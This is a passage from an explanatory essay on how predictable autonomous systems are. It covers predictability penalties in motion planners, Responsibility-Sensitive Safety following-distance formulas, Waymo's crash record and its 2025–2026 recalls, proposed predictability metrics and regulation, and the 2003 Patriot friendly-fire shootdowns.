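Chiva Gil and colleagues propose a cheaper method. A car already has a program that forecasts other road users, so it can use the same program to forecast itself. The result is an estimate of what others expect it to do. The planner then adds a penalty for departing from that expectation:

total cost = Σ over future steps k of [ J(k) + γᵏ × λ × KL(plan, forecast) ].

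J is the ordinary cost for things like slow progress and harsh steering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The weight λ sets how much predictability matters, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the penalty for later steps because forecasts of them will change anyway. If the plan and the forecast are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the divergence is half the square of the distance between their centres. The penalty is then 0.5 × λ for being 1 metre from the expected position and 4.5 × λ for being 3 metres away.

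The researchers tested the method on groups of robots that had to swap places. Without the penalty, each robot kept changing its plan as the others changed theirs. In the symmetrical version, a penalty weight of 2.5 cut the average size of these changes by about three quarters, from 2.12 to 0.52. The forecasting program made one way of passing slightly more expected than the other, and the penalty led all the robots to choose it.

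They then simulated cars at a T-junction and in a lane merge, 30 times for each setting. In a final experiment, one car with the new planner drove through Waymo's recordings of human traffic. This experiment used larger weights because the ordinary costs were on a different scale.

| Scenario | What went wrong | No penalty | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction, simulated cars | Deadlocks | 30% | 0% | 0% |
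| Lane merge, simulated cars | Deadlocks | 73.3% | 0% | 0% |
| First crossing, recorded traffic | Collisions | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Second crossing, recorded traffic | Collisions | 86.6% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Intersection, recorded traffic | Collisions | 26.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, recorded traffic | Collisions | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |

The weights were 2.5 and 5 for the simulated cars and 75 and 120 for the recorded traffic. In the deadlocks, two cars each hesitated and forecast that the other would keep hesitating. With the penalty, the merging car consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do, although nobody had programmed that rule. The simulated cars also travelled more than 60% farther on average at the moderate weight, because they no longer got stuck.

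The results with recorded traffic need a different explanation, because the recorded cars could not react to the test car, however predictable it was. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from avoiding distribution shift. The forecasting program had learned from human driving, and when the test car drove strangely, the program wrongly predicted that others would yield. When the car drove more like a person, the forecasts became more accurate. These results don't show that real drivers would find the car easier to predict.

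Zero collisions in 30 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 10%, which would be far too high on a real road. The simulated cars also all used the same forecasting program, whereas people have their own expectations. In the second crossing, a high weight brought some collisions back and halved the distance travelled. In another test, an observer wrongly believed that a robot was probably heading for goal A when its real goal was B. With a very high weight, the robot conformed to this belief and never reached B. A legible robot would have exaggerated its movement towards B to correct the observer.

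### Planning for the worst reasonable behaviour

Another approach is for the car to assume limits on what people might reasonably do, rather than predict what they probably will do, and to stay safe as long as they keep within those limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed such a system, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a driving technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a safety guarantee that did not depend on test mileage. They estimated that showing a car causes at most one death in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every software change.

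RSS is designed to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent one of them from hitting it. RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way when others fail to give it. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

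The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even accelerate during that time, then brakes at no less than a stated minimum rate. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision in this case:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

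or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car then brakes at b_min or more, and the front car brakes at b_max or less.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, the acceleration 3 m/s², the minimum braking of the rear car 4 m/s² and the maximum braking of the front car 8 m/s², then

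d = 20 + 1.5 + 23²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres.

The rear car travels 21.5 metres before it starts braking, by which time it has reached 23 m/s, and then needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Rear car brakes at no less than | Front car brakes at no more than | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 63 m |
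| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 41 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 68 m |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 88 m |

At this speed, a 41-metre gap is close to the two seconds that driving instructors often recommend. A 63-metre gap is more than three seconds, and in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, if the front car stays within its limits and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a computer program that checks each logical step to repeat the proof for following and braking. The paper also describes how to convert the verified model into code that engineers can test in a simulator.

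RSS's definitions also prevent the contradictions that the COLREGs can create for a ship with several others nearby. A car calculates the highest acceleration that each neighbouring vehicle allows and obeys the lowest of these limits, which satisfies all of them. This works because the duties never conflict. RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches quickly from behind, because such a duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

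### Does the guarantee depend on convenient assumptions?

The main objection to RSS is that its proof holds only while everyone stays within the assumed limits. Suppose a car follows at 62.6 metres and the one in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the rear car responds only as well as the formula requires, it will hit the front car at about 6 m/s, or 14 mph. A wet road might also prevent the rear car from braking at the required 4 m/s². A developer could choose mild limits, obtain a short following distance, and still call the car provably safe.

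Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed, but reply that no one can drive without such assumptions. Without an assumed limit on braking, a car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set the limits, with different values for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. The assumptions would then be public, and people could debate them before an accident.

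IEEE 2846, a standard that an international engineering association published in 2022, specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model must include, such as how hard they may brake, but it does not set the values. Two companies can therefore follow it and still choose different safe distances, much as two shipping companies can interpret "ample time" differently.

The reply is a convincing argument for making assumptions explicit, but it is less convincing as a claim about safety, because blaming the driver who braked too hard does not prevent the collision. If one emergency stop in 10,000 is harder than 8 m/s², the guarantee does not cover that stop. Regulators would therefore need data on how often people exceed each proposed limit.

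Limits of this kind have a great advantage over the forecasts that failed in Tempe, because a car can apply them to an object it has not identified. Herzberg was about 7 metres from the car's lane when the radar detected her. If Uber's software had assumed that any object on the road might move towards that lane at up to 2 metres per second, it would have calculated that she could reach the lane before the car passed. With a response time of 1 second and braking at 4 m/s², the car needed about 68 metres to stop, so it would have had to respond about three and a half seconds before the impact, whether it had classified her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or something else.

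The same assumption would not work on a busy street. A person on the pavement one metre from the lane could step into it within half a second, so a car at 20 m/s would have to brake for everyone near the kerb in the next 70 metres. To make progress, the car has to assume that most people on the pavement will stay there, and it needs a forecast to identify those who might not.

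## Land: Waymo's fleet, its crash record and its unexpected behaviour

Driverless taxis predict the movements of the people around them many millions of times a day. Nobody outside the companies can check individual predictions, but researchers can count crashes. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, has driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers, and its cars crash much less often. Yet between late 2025 and November 2026, its cars passed stopped school buses, stalled across San Francisco, drove into floodwater and entered freeway lanes where people were working.

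### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that were other people's fault. Its published rates and differences give these totals:

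| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Chance can't explain these differences. Waymo had only three serious crashes, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 8.8, is 85% below the 58 expected. Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo, it showed 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The figures have hardly changed since, although the mileage has nearly quintupled.

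The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers read reports of 736 crashes that several companies' automated cars had on public roads between 2021 and 2024. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22% of these to the police. Waymo cars with no human driver, which covered about 50 million miles in that period, were involved in 64 of these reportable crashes. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

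This result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. But at the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes, so the researchers would have had to dismiss well over a hundred wrongly for Waymo's true rate to match it. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, it was 4% higher.

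### How fair the comparison is

Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but human drivers don't report all of theirs. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes aren't reported to the police, and raises the human benchmark to include them. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction to the benchmark for serious injuries.

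Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often the busiest and most dangerous. This is reasonable, but the size of Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers then depends on a statistical model. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The figures cover different years and types of crash, so both may be right, but anyone quoting either one should specify the years and crash types.

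The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, described on Waymo's site, found that its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages. Newer cars with better safety equipment would therefore not close much of the gap.

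Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, which is the most important limit for what follows. The company says it hasn't yet driven enough on freeways for a statistical comparison.

### Are the miles enough to show fewer deaths?

Deaths are so rare that even this record doesn't settle whether the cars cause fewer of them. Suppose that human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average. If a fleet had the same rate and deaths were independent, its chance of driving n miles without one would be

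exp(−1.09 × n / 100 million).

The fleet has shown a lower rate at 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%, which happens at

n = 100 million × ln(20) / 1.09 = 275 million miles.

Waymo had almost reached that distance by June. Quartz (2026) reports that it had driven over 220 million miles by March, and Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it passed 275 million in early July and had driven about 360 million by the end of November.

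But that threshold applies only if nobody has died. The fleet would need 435 million miles with one death, 578 million with two and 711 million with three. On its site, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and doesn't say how many of the three crashes in that category were fatal. The company says it has not driven far enough to show a difference in deaths. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes freeways and country roads, where speeds are higher.

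Software updates weaken the inference further. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. If it replaced its software every eight weeks, each version would drive about 32 million miles. Even if nobody died, the 95% upper limit on that version's death rate would be 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate assumed above.

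A bad update would show up much sooner in injury crashes. At its average rate so far, the fleet would have about 11 in four weeks. A version that doubled the rate would have about 21, which would rarely happen by chance at the average rate. So the pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's process for approving software has worked so far, but only indirect evidence about the version on the road today. To assess each version, the company relies on tests before its release.

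### School buses

American drivers must wait for a stopped school bus until its red lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds in, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

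Waymo changed the software in November 2025 and filed the recall in December. Such a recall doesn't take the cars off the road, because the company can install the new software remotely. The Austin district still recorded at least five violations after Waymo said it had solved the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the violations it knew of had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The first fix seems to have failed, though later changes may have worked. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a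 violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

### A city without traffic lights

On a Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars had instructions to treat a dead signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. But many stayed where they were, as they do when a situation is unclear, and waited for help from remote staff, who couldn't keep up. These details come from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company magazine.

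The cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. The company suspended its service after the mayor demanded it.

A power cut can produce more requests for help than remote workers can handle. Suppose 20 workers each resolve one request a minute, and 500 cars each reach a dark junction every five minutes. If a quarter of those arrivals lead to a request, the workers receive 25 requests a minute and can handle 20, so the queue initially grows by five cars a minute. On a normal day, the same workers might be idle most of the time. The company had planned for cars to need help at different times, but during the power cut many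 needed it at once.

The cars may not do better in another blackout. GSMinfo reports that the mayor's office considers them good in normal conditions but unreliable in unusual ones, and that the city now uses virtual fences to keep them away from large events.

### Flooded roads

In spring 2026, floodwater washed an empty Waymo car off a road in San Antonio. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that the car had entered the water at reduced speed on a road with a 40 mph limit. On faster roads, the software could detect water the car couldn't cross, slow down and still continue, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A passenger would expect the car to stop. Waymo's software recognised the danger but responded wrongly, whereas the Tempe car had failed to recognise what was in front of it.

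As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and changed its maps. NHTSA records that all affected cars had this update by 20 April. But in May the company had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that by October Waymo said it had fixed the problem, though only more heavy rain will show whether it has.

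### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* lists these dates from the recall filing.

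Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights and that police chased it (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might enter an empty closed lane to avoid traffic merging beside it.

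Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. From 16 June it installed software to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, and it returned to freeways during the summer. But on 5 November the software failed to keep three cars out of an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo later told NHTSA of eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

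The software's handling of closures may be hard to fix because closures differ so much. A crew can close a lane with signs, cones, a parked truck or a person with a flag, and software that has learned to recognise thirteen past closures may miss one that is marked differently.

### The police traffic break and the freeway ban

On 6 November, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to get past California Highway Patrol officers who were making a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for instance so that a crew can clear debris ahead. Mack Hogan, who describes the incident in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because they obviously didn't want anyone to pass.

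Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The company suspended its freeway rides in every other market the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). It continued freeway tests with trained people behind the wheel, which California's ban on driverless operation does not cover, and its taxis still use city streets.

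Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy at the time. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a crash on 8 May in which an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but after passing traffic blocked its view of the officer, it drove forward into another vehicle, even though the signal still applied. Uber's software had made a similar mistake in Tempe when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

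Waymo finished installing the fix for this problem on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A few weeks of use can't show whether the fix works, because the cars rarely meet an officer at a junction and even more rarely lose sight of one.

### When many cars stop at once

Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road. The trigger was in the system on which all the cars depended, whereas in San Francisco it came from outside the cars. Both were correlated failures, and statistics on individual cars would have given little warning of either.

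Two hypothetical fleets have 1,000 cars each. In fleet A, each car has a 0.1% chance of stopping in any given hour, independently of the others. In fleet B, a shared fault stops all the cars at once in one hour out of every thousand. Both fleets average one stopped car per hour. In fleet A, more than six cars would almost never stop in the same hour, and tow trucks could deal with them. Fleet B would run perfectly for about six weeks on average and then block the whole city.

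When one car cannot resolve a situation, stopping is usually the safest response, so designers choose it. But a hundred stopped cars can block ambulances. Designers therefore need to test what happens when many cars enter their fallback state together, and to know how many cars the remote staff can assist at once. Crashes per mile would not show the difference between the two fleets.

### Why both records can be true

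Most of the surprises caused no crash, so they don't count in Waymo's comparison with human drivers. The injury figures don't include a car that passes a school bus without hitting the child who is crossing, or one that delays an ambulance. The comparison also excludes the freeway incidents because it covers only surface streets.

Unusual situations also make up a tiny part of all driving. Suppose that 99.9% of a fleet's miles are in ordinary conditions, where it crashes a fifth as often as people do. In the other 0.1% it crashes twenty times as often. Its overall rate, compared with that of human drivers, is

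0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.22.

The fleet is still 78% better than people overall, although it drives very badly in unusual situations. The same average would also not show whether the fleet was steadily improving at one kind of driving while getting worse at another.

Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road, but the crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Residents therefore see more incidents even though the rate that statisticians look at has improved.

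Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. He is right about ordinary city driving, where the data are strong. Replacing every driverless car with a human-driven one because of the freeway incidents would probably lead to more injuries.

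However, a closed lane is different from an ordinary road because people act on the prediction that it will stay empty. Workers turn their backs to the traffic and step between machines because they trust the cones and the patrol cars. Even if a Waymo in the lane avoids them, they can no longer rely on that prediction. One car at freeway speed could also kill several workers, and the three serious crashes on record are too few to show how likely this is. California's decision to stop the freeway service and leave the city service running seems sensible because it kept the cars in the operating domain where the evidence for their safety was good.

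### What the driver behind expects

A driver following a Waymo has to predict when it will brake. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 (48%) were rear-end collisions, while the expected share for human drivers is 17%. These figures don't separate crashes by which car was hit, but *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS report, covers the two types separately. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

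Every rear-end crash between two human drivers has one car that hits and one that gets hit, so human drivers should do each at about the same rate. If both human rates are set at 1, Waymo's rate is 0.09 for hitting the car in front and 0.60 for being hit from behind. Waymo would then be the car in front in about 87% of its rear-end crashes, which would account for roughly 40% of all its injury crashes. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of data.

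A car that avoids nearly all the crashes it could cause will mostly be in crashes that others cause, so the high share doesn't show that Waymo's cars brake strangely. Per mile, people run into Waymo's cars less often than they run into each other, which suggests that the cars are at least no harder to follow than cars driven by people. But Waymo's advantage is much smaller in these crashes than in most other kinds.

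There is other evidence that driverless cars brake unexpectedly. Engadget describes reports of dozens of injuries among test drivers at Waymo and its Amazon-owned competitor Zoox. The most common cause was abrupt braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine found that automated cars often stop dangerously for harmless objects beside the road.

Such a stop is dangerous because the driver behind can't see a reason for it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), 22.5 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 6 m/s². If the following driver brakes equally hard after one second, she stops with 7.5 metres to spare. But if the road ahead looks clear and she takes two seconds to believe the car is stopping, she hits it at about 9.5 m/s (21 mph).

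Software updates can also make what other drivers have learned about Waymo's cars out of date. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo made its software more aggressive so that the cars would drive more confidently. Drivers who have learned that a Waymo always waits may pull out in front of one that no longer does.

### Measuring predictability against human driving

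Existing safety standards barely address whether other people can anticipate what a car will do. ISO 26262, the main international standard for failures in vehicle electronics, considers controllability, which is how likely a driver is to prevent harm when something goes wrong. A driverless car has no driver to do this. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) suggest considering instead whether the car can hand control to a backup system in time and whether people nearby can anticipate its behaviour before they have to act.

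To measure the latter, they start with a reference model, which gives a probability for each way a vehicle might move over the next few seconds in a given situation. Engineers could build it from recordings of human driving. The car then receives four scores:

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | How much of the motion in the reference model is at least as unlikely as what the car did | 0.02 means that only 2% is as unusual |
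| Clarity of intent | How certain an observer would be about the car's goal, from 0 to 1 | With 80% for driving on, 10% for turning and 10% for stopping, the score is 0.42 |
| Consistency of signals | How long the turn signal precedes the movement, and how often the two conflict | A signal two seconds before a lane change, with no conflicts |
| Unexplained jerks | How often the car's acceleration changes abruptly without a good reason | Braking for a hidden pedestrian doesn't count; braking for nothing does |

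The clarity score is based on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It equals one minus the ratio of the entropy of the observer's beliefs to the highest entropy possible. Shinde and colleagues add a deadline for making the car's intention clear. If a pedestrian has to decide in four seconds whether to cross and needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the intention must be clear within 2.5 seconds. The worst of the four scores determines the car's overall grade, so smooth driving can't compensate for misleading signals.

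The weakness of the conformity score is that human data "may encode unsafe habits", as Shinde and colleagues acknowledge. If most drivers do 35 mph on a street with a limit of 25, a car that obeys the limit will look abnormal. They therefore treat an unusual score as something the manufacturer has to explain, not as proof of danger.

This protects a car that drives better than people, but it doesn't catch one that shares their faults. If many drivers in a town pass stopped school buses, a car that does the same will score well and nobody will ask for an explanation. A separate check against the law would have to catch it. The model would be least reliable in the situations that surprised Waymo's cars, because recordings of ordinary driving contain few traffic breaks or flooded roads. Shinde and colleagues want each model to include a rule for recognising when it doesn't apply. That is sensible,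 but it doesn't measure how predictable the car is in those situations.

### What regulators now require

California adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. Before a company can apply to offer a commercial service, it must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each round of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a driver would average only 0.2 reportable crashes over that distance, so the testing can reveal obvious faults but provides almost no information about the crash rate. Judging safety depends much more on the safety case, which the company must also prepare: a structured argument, with evidence, that the hardware,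 software and operations are safe.

Several rules address the kinds of problems that Waymo's cars have had. Police can now issue a formal notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area closed, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The closure rule would have helped in the power cut, but it would help less in a traffic break. A car at 60 mph covers two miles in two minutes, and the police may have no time to send a message, so the car still has to recognise what the patrol cars are doing.

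The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. These limits let the agency respond to a particular weakness without withdrawing a company's permit.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so the IIHS researchers couldn't calculate their crash rates. IIHS also warns that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. California's new rules require companies to report their mileage, along with system failures, cars that get stuck and hard braking. If the braking reports distinguish stops for a real hazard from stops for no reason, they could show how often each fleet's cars surprise the drivers behind them, including the many times those drivers stop without crashing.

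## Weapons: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the demand for predictable weapons

California could order Waymo's cars off the freeways until the company fixed them. An army can't rehearse a whole war beforehand, and it has less choice about the conditions its machines operate in because the enemy helps to set them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft ten days apart, killing three people. These accidents bear on whether the law should require weapons to be predictable, which diplomats have debated for more than a decade.

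Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. The computer tracks the objects the radar detects, and classifies them largely by how they fly. The crew can approve each launch or set the system to fire automatically.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. It was descending through nearly 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile struck it and killed both crewmen. The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reconstructs what the Patriot battery's crew saw. They were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was flying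 straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which an allied aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

The Patriot crew followed their rules, and US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. The inquiry found that every safeguard that might have saved the Tornado was missing or inadequate that night.

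| Safeguard | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Classification by flight path | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a normal descent could meet them |
| Encrypted friend-or-foe reply | The aircraft's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display |
| Unencrypted friend-or-foe reply | The battery had not loaded the codes |
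| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Planned routes for returning aircraft | The planners had not allowed for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries |
| The crew's judgement | Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and gave little attention to false alarms |

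If each of these six safeguards failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all six would fail together once in a million flights. But the broad criteria, the routes and the training were the same on every flight, so only three safeguards remained, and all three would fail together once in a thousand flights. Two of those three may also have shared a weakness, because the inquiry thought that poor communications might have made it harder to obtain the codes. If those two always failed together, the chance of all three failing would be one in a hundred. These figures are invented, but they show how a system with six layers of protection can be only a little safer than one with two.

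The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew had little reason to expect this, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

### A missile that two batteries reported

The first battery was isolated, but connecting batteries so that they could check one another did not prevent the shootdown on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook an F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. According to a copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary does not explain the misidentification, but it does describe the command centre ordering the battery that seemed to be under attack to launch status.

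Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons at a Washington think tank, gives a fuller account in *Army of None* (2018). He writes that the battery was ordered only to ready its launchers, but because it was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready. He suggests that radars operating unusually close together interfered with each other and produced a false track.

Reports of the same missile from two batteries would be strong evidence if the batteries' errors were independent. If both ran the same software and their radars interfered with each other, the second report added very little. The command centre had more information than the isolated crew in Kuwait, but its staff could not tell that their sources shared a fault.

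Pilots also had to predict how Patriot batteries would behave. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, AP reported at the time. The crew in Kuwait that shot down the Tornado had feared an attack by an Iraqi missile of the same type.

### Why earlier tests had not prepared the crews

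The Army had tested Patriot for years, and in some respects it worked well in Iraq. It destroyed nine ballistic missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. But there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy targets in the sky. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in a January 2005 report. The board counted about 41,000 allied flights and about 60 Patriot units, and reasoned that with millions of possible encounters, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

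Suppose Patriot recognises every real missile and wrongly labels one flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it would produce about four false labels and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its "missiles" would be allied aircraft. In a war with 900 missiles and 400 flights, the same system would almost never be wrong when it reported a missile. Crews who learned to trust Patriot while training for heavy missile attacks were right to trust it in that kind of war, but the war in Iraq was different. The problem was worse for anti-radiation missiles, because if Iraq fired none, every symbol for one was false, however accurate the computer. The British inquiry made a similar point when it said that the criteria should have reflected the known Iraqi threat.

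Some of the trouble was foreseeable. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles (CBS-11 News (2004)). The Register (2004) quotes an account in which a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot!" If the account is accurate, someone who knew the system well could anticipate an error that its operators could not.

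The board recommended changing software, displays and training to give operators more control over the battery's main actions. More human control would reduce such errors but not end them. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet after months of Houthi missile attacks. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as an anti-ship missile, and how someone on the radio then called for the shooting to stop.

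### Normal accidents and operational risk

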